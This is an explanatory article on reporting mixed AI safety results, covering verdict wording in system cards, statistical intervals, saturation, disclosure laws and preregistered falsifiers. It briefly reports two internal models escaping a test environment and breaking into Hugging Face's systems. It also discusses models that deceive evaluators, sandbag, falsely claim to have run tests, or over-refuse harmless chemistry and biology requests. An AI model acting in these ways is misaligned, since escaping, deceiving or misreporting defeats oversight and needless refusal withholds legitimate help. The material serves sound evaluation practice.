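# How to report AI safety experiments that partly fail

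## What a partly failed safety experiment is, and where it gets reported

An AI safety experiment tests whether an artificial intelligence system could cause harm, or whether some technique would prevent that harm. Most current experiments study large language models, programs that are trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. University groups, government institutes and the companies that build the models (the "developers") all run such experiments. Many produce a mixed result, in which part of a claim is supported and another part fails or remains unresolved. Whoever ran the experiment must then give a verdict, a stated conclusion about the claim such as "met", "missed" or "inconclusive". Readers who never see the data may rely on that verdict when they decide whether to use a technique or trust a model.

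Researchers disagree about how to reach and word the verdict on a partly failed experiment. Developers now usually weigh all the evidence and explain their judgement. Under other proposals, researchers state in advance which result would prove them wrong, or a journal accepts their study before any results exist. Another proposal has researchers choose from a fixed scale of verdicts.

### Two kinds of experiment

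Some experiments test a method. For example, to find out whether a new kind of training makes a model less deceptive, a team can train one copy of the model that way, leave another copy alone, and count how often each lies in the same situations. The experiment fails if the copies lie equally often, or if the difference is too small to be useful.

Other experiments test whether a model is dangerous. In a "dangerous capability evaluation", evaluators give the model questions or tasks, such as finding the fault in a virology procedure, and score its answers. The developer usually hopes for a low score, because a high one undermines the claim that the model is safe to release without further safeguards. This makes the word "failure" ambiguous. It can mean that the model scored low, that it scored high and so weakened the case for release, or that the test didn't measure the capability at all.

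A report therefore needs to explain a low score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, points out that readers often cannot tell what caused one. The model may lack the ability. The evaluators may have done too little elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do, for instance with better instructions or extra tools. Or the model's safeguards may have been switched on, and nobody tried hard to get round them. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens will score badly on a pathogen test, and a user who later finds a way past the refusals will have a more capable system than the score suggested.

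Weak tests spoil method experiments too. If the untreated model hardly ever lies in the chosen situations, no training can reduce its lying by much. The team then doesn't get the finding it wanted, so it has a reason to look for a fault in the test. The people running a dangerous capability evaluation have less reason to look, because a weak test gives the result the developer was hoping for.

### Five ways to fail in part

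A single experiment can show more than one of these patterns. The examples are imaginary.

- The target is missed but the effect is real. Training was meant to halve a model's rate of lying; the rate falls by a third, far more than chance would explain.
- One planned measure succeeds and another fails. The model tells fewer outright lies but leaves out awkward facts as often as before.
- The result holds for some models only. The training works on two small models and does nothing for the largest.
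- The benefit brings a side effect. The model stops helping with nerve agents and also starts refusing school chemistry.
- The test proves invalid or saturated. The old model and the new one both score 97% on a weapons quiz, so the quiz cannot show which of them knows more.

Saturation means that models score so near a test's maximum that the test no longer separates them, and it can be hard to spot. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a likely case from OpenAI's spring 2025 report on its o3 model. OpenAI used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory protocols, with one correct choice per question. On this version, o3 and its predecessor o1 tied at 59%. SecureBio, which made the test, later ran both models on a harder version that requires picking out every correct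 choice, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. A reader who saw only the tie would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached its saturation point. This explanation is uncertain, because 59% looks far below any ceiling and OpenAI had also used an early variant of the test with slightly different questions.

### Intervals, thresholds and margins

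Suppose a model answers 110 of 200 questions correctly, a score of 55%. Another 200 questions of the same sort would probably have given a slightly different score, partly by chance. A confidence interval measures this uncertainty, and the usual 95% interval for this score runs from about 48% to 62%. If the evaluators repeated the test many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the model's true success rate. With 2,000 questions and the same score, the interval would shrink to between 53% and 57%.

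The interval accounts only for chance variation. Adding more questions will not help if they have little to do with making a weapon. Developers also do not always report intervals. Of the three company reports that Reed and colleagues compared, only Google DeepMind's included labelled intervals for the virology test, but it left out the scores of human experts, which the other two included.

A threshold is a level of capability or risk at which a developer's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. It usually describes what a model could do in the world, such as give a novice real help in making a pathogen. A test yields a percentage, so somebody has to say which percentages count as evidence about the threshold. The strongest evidence is a rule-out result, which shows that the model lacks the capability of concern, or a rule-in result, which shows that the model has it.

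McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60%. Choosing from a list of answers is probably much easier than helping at a real bench, so a score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill. A score of 60% or more is only minor evidence that the model has the skill, and calls for further testing. With 200 questions, the interval around the imaginary model's 55% extends above 60%, so the evaluators could not be confident that its true rate was below the threshold. With 2,000 questions, they could be. McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to state whether they set such thresholds before or after running the test.

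To show that nothing changed, a team needs more than the lack of a clear difference, because a small test will often miss even a large one. A team that wants to report that its safety training did not make the model worse at programming can set an equivalence margin, which is the largest difference that everyone agrees in advance is too small to matter, such as two percentage points. If the whole confidence interval for the change lies within two points of zero, the team may report that programming ability stayed the same for practical purposes. If the interval runs from a loss of five points to a gain of three, the result is inconclusive, because the true change could be negligible or large enough to matter.

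### Overclaiming and burying

Reports of mixed results can go wrong by overclaiming, which is stating more than the evidence supports, or by burying the failure, which is leaving it out or putting it where few readers will find it. The team whose training reduced outright lies but not omissions would be overclaiming if it announced that it had made the model honest. It would be burying the failure if it correctly reported that lies had fallen but mentioned the omissions only in an appendix.

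*Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI researchers mostly understand rigour as the correct use of mathematical and computational methods, and that this narrow view has contributed to overblown claims about what AI can do. It proposes further kinds of rigour, including reporting rigour (whether researchers communicate their findings clearly and appropriately) and interpretative rigour (whether the evidence supports their conclusions). Burying is mainly a fault of reporting and overclaiming mainly one of interpretation, and an experiment with faultless statistics can suffer from both.

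Teams can also overclaim failure or danger, for example by calling a method worthless because it missed its target, even though it had a real effect. A developer also overclaims if it treats one high score on an easy quiz as proof that a model can help build a weapon.

Burying is the harder error to catch from outside, because every published sentence may be true. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market, while many patients faced a substantial heart risk. Their AI examples are milder and so far come from reports of general ability rather than danger. Some companies have tried several variants of a model to suit a particular benchmark (a standard set of test questions), and some have compared their model with a competitor's outdated scores. Medical researchers call wording "spin"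 when it makes a result look better than the planned analysis supports.

### Papers, system cards and risk reports

The documents in which developers now report most of their safety tests are based on an idea from 2018, when *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues) suggested that every released model should come with a record of one or two pages. The researchers, most of them at Google, were worried about systems such as commercial face recognition, which made errors especially often on darker-skinned women. Those errors came to light only after the products were in use. A "model card" would state what the model was for, what it was not for, how its makers had tested it, and what caveats applied. The paper included two example cards, one for a program that detects smiles in photographs and one for a program that detects abusive comments.

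The format covered partial failure from the start. The central demand was for results broken down by group and by combinations of groups, because a good average can hide a bad result for some of the people a system serves. For example, a system might do acceptably for women overall and for darker-skinned people overall but badly for darker-skinned women.

In practice, model cards have often had missing or incomplete sections on evaluation and limitations, where a reader would look for a mixed result. Liang and colleagues found this in a 2024 analysis of a large number of cards, according to *MetaGAI* (2026), a paper on generating such documents automatically.

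For the most advanced models, the card has grown into a system card, also called a model card or model report, which the developer publishes with a model to report its tests, safeguards and risks. The developer's staff write it, sometimes with contributions from outside evaluators. McCaslin and colleagues note that the staff often work under intense time pressure, because the release follows a commercial schedule. A risk report is a periodic document that gives the developer's overall assessment of the risks from all its models. Researchers at universities, institutes and companies generally publish papers when a study is done, with or without peer review. Experiments on methods mostly appear in papers and dangerous capability evaluations mostly in system cards, although system cards also report how well the model's safeguards worked.

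### What developers must publish

Until recently all this was voluntary. In the European Union, the AI Act now places duties on the providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and an optional Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to show that they comply. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as signatories, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. The rules took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

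The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits signatories to sending a detailed Model Report to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for such models, normally by the time a model goes on the market. The report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks (roughly, large-scale harms from the most advanced models), with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also justify the judgement that the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Signatories have to publish only a summarised version, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information from it. A mixed result could therefore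 be reported in full to the regulator but reduced to a single line in the public summary, or never made public.

California's law puts more weight on publication. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). SB 53 (2025) defines a "large frontier developer" as a company with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. When such a developer releases a new model of that size, or substantially modifies an old one, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It can do this in a system card. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify the redactions as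 far as those concerns allow.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. That covers serious overclaiming about safety. It is much less clear whether it covers a summary that contains only true sentences but leaves out the part of a test that failed. The law does not prescribe how to word a mixed result.

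The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists New York and Illinois as having enacted their own frontier AI laws on transparency and incident reporting. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe California's SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies the power to check it. These checks have gaps. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, California's rules did not require OpenAI to disclose the incident. OpenAI disclosed it anyway, and in August asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Experiments on methods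 are mostly outside these rules. Neither the Code nor SB 53 requires a university team to publish anything about a training technique that only partly worked.

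## Weighing all the evidence and explaining the judgement: current system cards

The European and American rules require developers to disclose test results, but developers still decide how to interpret mixed results. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which make the Claude, GPT and Gemini models, do this in much the same way. Each company has a safety policy that describes its thresholds in words. Before a release, staff run many tests, ask outside specialists to try the model, weigh all the evidence together rather than relying on any single score, and publish a verdict with their reasons.

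Anthropic moved further in this direction in February 2026, when it adopted a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the new policy puts less emphasis on rule-in and rule-out thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low after Mythos Preview, but it had to rely partly on judgement calls because the model saturated many of the concrete tests.

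Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is a more recent and detailed example. Both are versions of one model. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which blocks risky requests in biology and computer security. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly.

### Why the companies rely on judgement

The tests behind a written threshold may be useful for only a few months, even though the threshold itself can stay in force for years. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI retired two cybersecurity tests because recent models had saturated them. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. That score was hard to interpret because, on one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw and attacked through a different one it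 recalled. OpenAI therefore built another version of the test from flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff.

By November OpenAI was trying more new tests on Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 results that biologists have not yet made public. If OpenAI had written its older tests into its policy, it would have had to keep following numbers that were no longer very informative or rewrite the policy every few months.

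It is also hard to say in advance what score on a new test should cause concern. In one of the September tests, models had to predict how viruses that infect bacteria would evolve. OpenAI measured the error in the predictions, so lower scores were better, and set an "indicative threshold" of 9.40. To set it, the company built a baseline from experimental data, held several rounds of internal discussion and surveyed 14 outside experts. Astra scored 13.13, much worse than the threshold. OpenAI acknowledged that the threshold was hard to set and that the test was not directly relevant to any threat. It would be odd to let this one score settle whether Astra could help someone design a pathogen.

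The available evidence also differs from one threat to another. Researchers can test whether a model can break into a web browser by letting it try on a real one in a laboratory. They cannot run an equivalent test with a biological weapon, so they give the model questions and harmless design problems, and ask specialists how useful its advice was. The specialists may disagree. Anthropic reports that two chemistry experts who worked with Mythos 5.1 found its help comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero out of four, so an average score would not reflect any of their views.

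Some important evidence has to stay secret. OpenAI withheld the names of products in which Astra had found new flaws, because attackers might use the flaws before anyone fixed them. Anthropic measures how much AI speeds up the company's research, and it redacted many of these measures from the public version of its August 2026 risk report. Staff who see everything can weigh this evidence, whereas a rule based only on published results would exclude it. But readers must take the company's word for evidence that they cannot see and that may be decisive.

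Meanwhile the company has to decide whether to release the model, often within weeks. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), some capability scores were a little higher than GPT-6 Astra's and others were lower. The most serious finding was that an early variant, tested with its external filters switched off, refused only 2.1% of requests for help getting DNA sequences past the checks that manufacturers run on orders. Earlier models in this state had refused every such request. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused them all. A company that checked only whether capability scores had crossed a threshold would have missed the safeguard problem.

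### When the judgement goes against the test scores

Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain known weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It has "CB-2" capabilities if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the world's few leading specialists, whose scarce skills are now the main barrier to developing new weapons.

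Anthropic used two automated tests for CB-2, both with Dyno Therapeutics. In one, the model received RNA sequences with a measured score for each, then had to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. Dyno had given this task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. Anthropic's first threshold was the 75th percentile of their results. Mythos 5.1 passed it on both prediction and design, and one of its eight attempts at prediction beat the best human.

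In the other test, Mythos 5.1 had to judge which altered versions of a harmless virus's outer shell would assemble properly. It also passed the threshold for this test, which was the score of a specialised protein model.

Anthropic nevertheless determined that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the CB-2 threshold. It considers the automated tests "necessary but not sufficient", and it gave much weight to people who had worked with the model. They rated its help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means the kind of rare insights a world-leading expert could offer. The biologists' median rating was 2, and no expert has yet given any Claude model a 4. Reviewers found dose figures that turned out to be guesses, quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more, and a tendency to return to the same design whatever the instructions.

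One exercise supported the opposite conclusion. Five biologists, each paired with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The two teams that included experts in plant disease scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed with its partner in the exercise that the generalists had largely made up for their lack of expertise. This comes fairly close to what CB-2 describes, although the task was defensive and far narrower than developing a weapon from start to finish.

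Anthropic also disclosed that the experts generally used an earlier version of the model without safeguards. It suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat worse in that version than in the final one, so the experts may have underrated the model that Anthropic released. The company writes that this modestly reduces its confidence.

This is the practice at its best, because a reader who doubts the verdict can see exactly what to dispute. But Anthropic does not say how much the model would have to improve to reach CB-2. It lists four weaknesses that it considers disqualifying: a shortage of original ideas, poor strategic judgement, unreliable accounts of the scientific literature, and poor technical calibration, such as protocols that ignore the space and staff available. It does not explain whether one of these alone would keep a future model below CB-2. The automated tests cannot settle this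 either. If a test is necessary but not sufficient, failing it is evidence that the model lacks the capability, but passing it leaves the question open.

A critic could object that Anthropic might have reached the same verdict whatever the scores had been. Anthropic's defenders can reply that the four weaknesses are specific enough for outside biologists to look for, and that a pass mark on an RNA puzzle could not measure strategic judgement. Both points seem fair. How much weight Anthropic's reasons deserve depends on whether outsiders are allowed to check them.

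### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how a verdict can change as evidence comes in. The company's policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets a High level and a higher Critical level for each kind of risk. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

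On August 7, 2026, while Astra was still in development, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level, a conclusion it had reached the night before. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company immediately isolated the test environments, restricted network access, strengthened the protection of the model's files, and began monitoring all Astra's work as an agent. It also paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

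On September 1, OpenAI gave a firmer judgement in *Path to Astra* (2026), stating that it now believed Astra "meets" the Critical threshold. Part of the evidence came from trials in which experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts then realised that their copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found a way to take full control of a well-protected operating system.

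Not all the evidence agreed. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, up from 34 for OpenAI's previous model. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI printed these results in the same section as its own, but did not explain there how it reconciled the two sets or how many systems count as "many". The verdict is still reasonable, because one successful attack on an official browser release is stronger evidence about Astra's ability than several failures elsewhere. It would have helped if OpenAI had made that argument in the section.

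The two announcements came 25 days apart. If OpenAI had waited for the second before tightening its controls, its staff would have kept working with a Critical-level model under weaker controls for most of August. The wording also let outsiders see that the company acted on a suspicion in August and had a finding in September.

### What the verdict words commit a company to

Other verdicts are harder to interpret, partly because the same verb can report evidence in one card and a decision in another. OpenAI wrote in its July 2025 announcement of the *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it had "decided to treat" the product as High capability in biology and chemistry. That wording reports a decision, which led to the associated safeguards.

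By November 2026, OpenAI's wording was firmer. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's determination that both new models "meet" the High threshold for biology and chemistry and the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Astra also meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement, but Sol does not. The two documents are 16 months apart, so the change from "treat" to "meet" may reflect stronger models as much as a new style of reporting.

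Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, praised OpenAI for admitting the self-improvement result. He also doubted that the models deserved the Critical level in biology, but was "not so confident that they don't". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) at least sorts its biology tests into those for the High level, those for the Critical level and those that are only informative, so a reader can see which results bear on which verdict.

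Google calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It also uses alert thresholds, which are meant to give warning before a model reaches such a level. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for one kind of cyber attack but not the critical level. Its newest report, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), has a chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks that covers critical capability levels and a second set of levels, abbreviated as TCL, in separate sections. The chapter then covers tests by outsiders, and whether the model noticed that it was being tested or underperformed on purpose, before it gives a conclusion.

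The table sets out the main wordings and what a reader can hold the company to in each case.

| Wording | Example | What the company has committed itself to |
|---|---|---|
| "meets", "has" | OpenAI on Astra and the Critical cyber level | A finding that the capability exists. Later evidence could prove it wrong. |
| "does not cross", "does not reach" | Anthropic on Mythos 5.1 and CB-2 | A finding that the model falls short. The company may add safeguards anyway. |
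| "not applicable" | Anthropic on the risk that Mythos 5.1 could automate research | The same finding, although the words may suggest that the question never arose. |
| "may cross" | Anthropic on the CB-1 test results | Only that the capability is possible. |
| "cannot rule out" | OpenAI on Astra in August | That the evidence is too strong to dismiss. Whether the model has the capability remains open. |
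| "treated as" | OpenAI on ChatGPT agent | An action. The company applies the safeguards that the capability would call for. |
| "inconclusive" | Anthropic on a test of political manipulation | That this test cannot decide the matter. |
| "alert threshold reached" | Google on Gemini 2.5 Pro | A warning that a later model may soon reach the critical level. |
| "low", "very low" | Anthropic on catastrophic risk | An estimate of the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. |

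The words in the last row are easy to confuse with the others. The risk from a highly capable model can still be low if the safeguards are good. Anthropic considers the catastrophic risk in the CB-1 category "low, but still not negligible" because of its protections, but that rating doesn't show whether the model could help a novice if those protections failed. In the same card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk posed by the model's own misconduct from "very low" to "low".

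A "does not cross" verdict also needs careful explanation. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 wider restrictions on biology than weaker models, despite a negative verdict on CB-2. Readers might infer from the safeguards alone that the model had crossed the threshold, or from the verdict alone that Anthropic had no particular worry. In the June card for the previous model, Mythos 5, Anthropic had called its negative CB-2 verdict "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In September, it held the verdict "with some uncertainty" in the summary, but simply "determined" it in the main text.

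### The CB-1 verdict on Mythos 5.1

The CB-1 verdict in the September card varies more than the CB-2 verdict. Anthropic used three automated tests for CB-1 and stated what result it would consider notable in each.

The two long-form virology tasks test whether a model can work through the whole process of acquiring a pathogen. Anthropic's bar for both was a score above 0.80, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the laboratory troubleshooting test on which OpenAI's o3 and o1 once tied, the bar was the average score of human experts, 0.221. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. The test on evading DNA screening gave a mixed result below Anthropic's lowest level of concern.

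A score of 0.81 barely passes a bar of 0.80, and on its own it would be weak grounds for any verdict. The margin is wider on the second task. On the troubleshooting test, the margin is so wide that no plausible error could close it, but small differences between models mean little. Anthropic had recently updated its version of this test. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version, while Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59 on the new one. The models' order reversed because of the software that ran the test, and Anthropic rightly declined to draw any conclusion from it.

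Because the margin is so wide, the expert average also no longer helps to distinguish one leading model from another. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% in November, and it puts the expert baseline at 21.6%. The test itself is not saturated, because the best models still get about four questions in ten wrong. But any company that compares a leading model with the expert average can expect the model to pass, and learns very little from that result.

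A pass also does not show that the model has CB-1 capabilities. As McCaslin and colleagues argued, a high score on a multiple-choice test is only minor evidence of laboratory skill. The three automated tests measure what the model can do on its own, whereas the threshold concerns what a person with an undergraduate degree could do with the model's help, in a real laboratory, with materials that are hard to get and easy to spoil.

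Anthropic therefore had results that were consistent with CB-1 but did not establish it. It described the position in three ways.

- In the executive summary, the company writes: "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities".
- In the summary of findings, it writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the threshold. It adds that Mythos 5.1 is generally more capable than earlier models, which it has "conservatively treated as having CB-1 capabilities", and that it is applying the same kinds of protection.
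- After the test results, it writes that they support the assessment that the model's capabilities "may cross the CB-1 threshold".

These are a finding, a precaution and a possibility. The precaution is reasonably consistent with the possibility, since a company that thinks a model may have a dangerous capability has good reason to act as though it does. The finding is a stronger claim, and it is the one most people will see, because it is on the second page of a document of more than 200 pages.

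The definition of CB-1 changes along with the verdict. In the executive summary, CB-1 means the model could "meaningfully help" someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon. In the body of the card, the model must "significantly help" such people create or obtain weapons and also deploy them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It takes less evidence to show that a model meets the first definition. Anthropic may have meant only to shorten the definition, but the shorter version makes the confident verdict look better supported than it is.

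Anthropic had worded this more carefully three months earlier, writing in the June summary for Mythos 5 that "we treat the model as having" CB-1 capabilities. The September summary changed "treat" to "judge", although the two models scored 0.59 and 0.58 on the troubleshooting test and Anthropic described the newer model's overall gains in this area as modest. The September card also states that Mythos 5.1 gets "the same CB-1 designation" as Mythos 5. Probably nothing of substance had changed and somebody just wrote the sentence differently, but a regulator who compared the two summaries could easily have concluded that Anthropic had found new evidence of danger.

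### What precaution gains, and what the wording can lose

The decision to apply the CB-1 protections is easy to defend. Settling whether Mythos 5.1 crosses the threshold would require watching people without specialist training try to make a weapon with its help, or running a safe but convincingly realistic imitation. Such a study would be slow and expensive, and a newer model might replace Mythos 5.1 before the results were ready. A company should not wait for proof that a model is dangerous before protecting it, because many people could die if a dangerous model is left unprotected, whereas protecting a harmless one costs some users access to legitimate help.

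But precautionary filters also burden users when they block harmless requests by mistake. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut by about 85% the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked, in order to reduce these false positives. Virology, toxicology and other work that could be used for good or harm stayed off limits. Precautions can be partial and temporary, and a company can adjust them as it learns which restrictions help.

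But to judge such a change, outsiders need to know what the company has found out about the model. Suppose Anthropic relaxes the restrictions on virology as well. If it has established that its models can help a novice make a weapon, relaxing them would be alarming, and it would need to show that its other defences were sufficient. If it has only been treating the models as dangerous while the question was open, new evidence that they are less useful to novices than it feared might justify the change. In a summary, the word "has" suggests the first situation, and "treated as" suggests the second.

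Describing an action as if it were a finding also makes it harder to notice when the company is wrong. The claim that a company treats a model as having a capability is true as long as the company applies the safeguards, even if the model lacks the capability. Test results are needed to show that the model has the capability, and the claim about the company's action needs proof that the safeguards exist and work. When Anthropic doesn't separate the two claims, a reader may take strong evidence that the filters work as evidence that the model has the capability.

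Another risk is that people stop asking whether the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic openly says that it may spend less time discussing this when the relevant safeguards are already in place. That is a sensible use of staff who have other dangers to assess, but it means that a threshold treated as crossed only as a precaution can come to be accepted as crossed without anyone having shown that it was. The arrangement has continued in the next release. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November, Fable still has strong biology safeguards, and organisations doing biomedical research can still apply for Mythos.

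Overstating a danger can mislead people, even though it errs on the side of safety. Other developers may assume that any model with similar scores can help a novice build a weapon, and lawmakers may base rules on a capability that nobody has demonstrated. If people later learn that the evidence showed only that the model might have this capability, they will have less reason to believe the next warning.

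Anthropic could have avoided the problem without weakening any safeguards by writing in its summary that it does not know whether Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities, that the model passed the bars on two of the three automated tests, and that it is applying the full CB-1 protections in the meantime.

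## Naming in advance the result that would prove the claim wrong

Anthropic published the scores it would consider notable on its CB-1 tests, and Mythos 5.1 passed two of the three, but nobody could have worked out the verdict from those scores. Some researchers want developers to go further and name, before running a test, a result that would show their claim to be false, called here a precommitted falsifier. If that result occurred, the developer would have to report that the claim had failed.

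People who hold this view accept that a team can learn useful things from a failed test and should publish them. They object when a team decides what counts as failure after seeing the results.

### Why a test has to be able to fail

The idea goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a claim is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. Someone who would call a model "broadly safe" whatever the tests showed has not made a scientific claim in this sense.

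Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, sets a stricter standard, which she calls severity. As Choi describes it in *Preregistration and Predictivism*, passing a test is strong evidence for a theory if the test was highly capable of finding flaws in it, but little or no evidence if the test had little or no capability of finding them.

Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to be honest or deceptive, and gives it a test that honest models pass 95% of the time. A pass raises the chance that the model is honest from 50% to about 51% if deceptive models pass 90% of the time, but to 95% if they pass only 5% of the time. The published score would be the same in both cases, so readers need to know how often deceptive models pass to judge how strongly the score suggests that the model is honest.

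A critic of Anthropic's 2025 system card for its Claude 4 models asked what result would have proved its claims wrong. As the critic understood the process, Anthropic ran the same tests on successive versions of the model during training, used the results to correct the training, and released a version once it passed most of them. A model chosen this way is bound to pass most of the tests. If Claude had been deceptive and had known when it was being tested, the critic argued, the system card might have looked much the same.

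Members of Anthropic's team replied that they had not trained the model against a fixed set of tests like this. They had also examined earlier versions and thought a deceptive model would very likely have slipped up at some stage. They added that they had not meant the assessment to prove that the model was safe. One of them acknowledged that the team had not kept any tests aside until the end, but said it had done enough similar work not to be worried.

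The point about earlier versions is a reasonable argument that the assessment was severe. It would have been more convincing if Anthropic had written down beforehand what slips it expected from a deceptive model, and how often, then reported finding none. Holding back a few tests and running them once, after training finished, would also have helped.

### Why the date matters

The date of a prediction doesn't change the data. On one account, how strongly the data support a claim depends on whether the researcher used them to shape it. Choi discusses the famous case of Mercury's orbit. Astronomers knew about an unexplained drift in the orbit long before Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for it, yet scientists rightly took the drift as strong support for the theory, because Einstein had not used it to construct the theory.

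Outsiders usually cannot see whether that happened. A preregistration makes it easier to check, because it is a dated record of the hypotheses, measures and analysis, filed before anyone has seen the data. In an example Choi adapts from the philosopher Marc Lange, a paper reports 20 coin flips that alternate perfectly between heads and tails. The pattern looks like strong evidence of something until a reader finds that the preregistration planned 35 flips. The researcher could have produced the pattern from ordinary random flips by leaving out 15 of them.

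An AI team can bias its results towards its claim without intending to deceive anyone. It might drop a few test questions because they seem badly written, rerun a model after a software fault, and leave out another model because it keeps refusing to answer. Each decision may be defensible, but if the team makes them after seeing the results, it will tend to notice the faults that hurt its claim.

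### How to write a falsifier

A usable falsifier has six parts. The table illustrates them with an imaginary team that wants to stop a model from saying it has run a software test when it hasn't. The team compares a copy of the model with the new training to a copy without it.

| Part | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The training at least halves the rate of false reports. | The team announces that the model is "more honest", whatever improved. |
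| Measure | The share of 1,000 coding tasks in which the model's report contradicts the computer's log. | The team calculates several scores and publishes the best. |
| Number | Divide the trained copy's rate by the untrained copy's. The claim is false if the whole 95% interval for this ratio is above 0.5, and supported if the whole interval is below 0.5. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. | A slight improvement passes for success. |
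| Conditions | The exact model version, the full prompts, the settings and tools, and one attempt per task. | The team tries kinder conditions until the result improves. |
| Consequence | If the claim is false, the company keeps its existing monitoring, and the summary of the report states that the training missed its target. | A bad result changes nothing. |
| Invalid run | The run does not count if the untrained copy makes fewer than 100 false reports, or if more than 2% of the logs are missing. | The team throws out a disappointing run, or keeps one that could not have gone badly. |

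Suppose the untrained copy makes 300 false reports and the trained copy makes 200. The ratio is 0.67, with an interval from about 0.57 to 0.78. The whole interval is above 0.5, so the claim is false. It is also below 1, so the training did reduce false reports, by roughly a third. The team can report both facts, but because it set the target beforehand, it cannot substitute the improvement for the missed target in the summary.

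With only 100 tasks and the same rates (30 false reports against 20), the interval would run from about 0.41 to 1.09. The training might have cut false reports by more than half or had no effect, so the verdict would be "inconclusive". Before registering the plan, the team should therefore work out how many tasks it needs.

The rule for invalid runs should depend only on things the team can check without knowing which copy did better. The number of false reports from the untrained copy is a good choice, since it shows only whether the training had anything to improve. It would be a bad idea to invalidate runs because their results look implausible, since disappointing results often look implausible to people who hoped for better.

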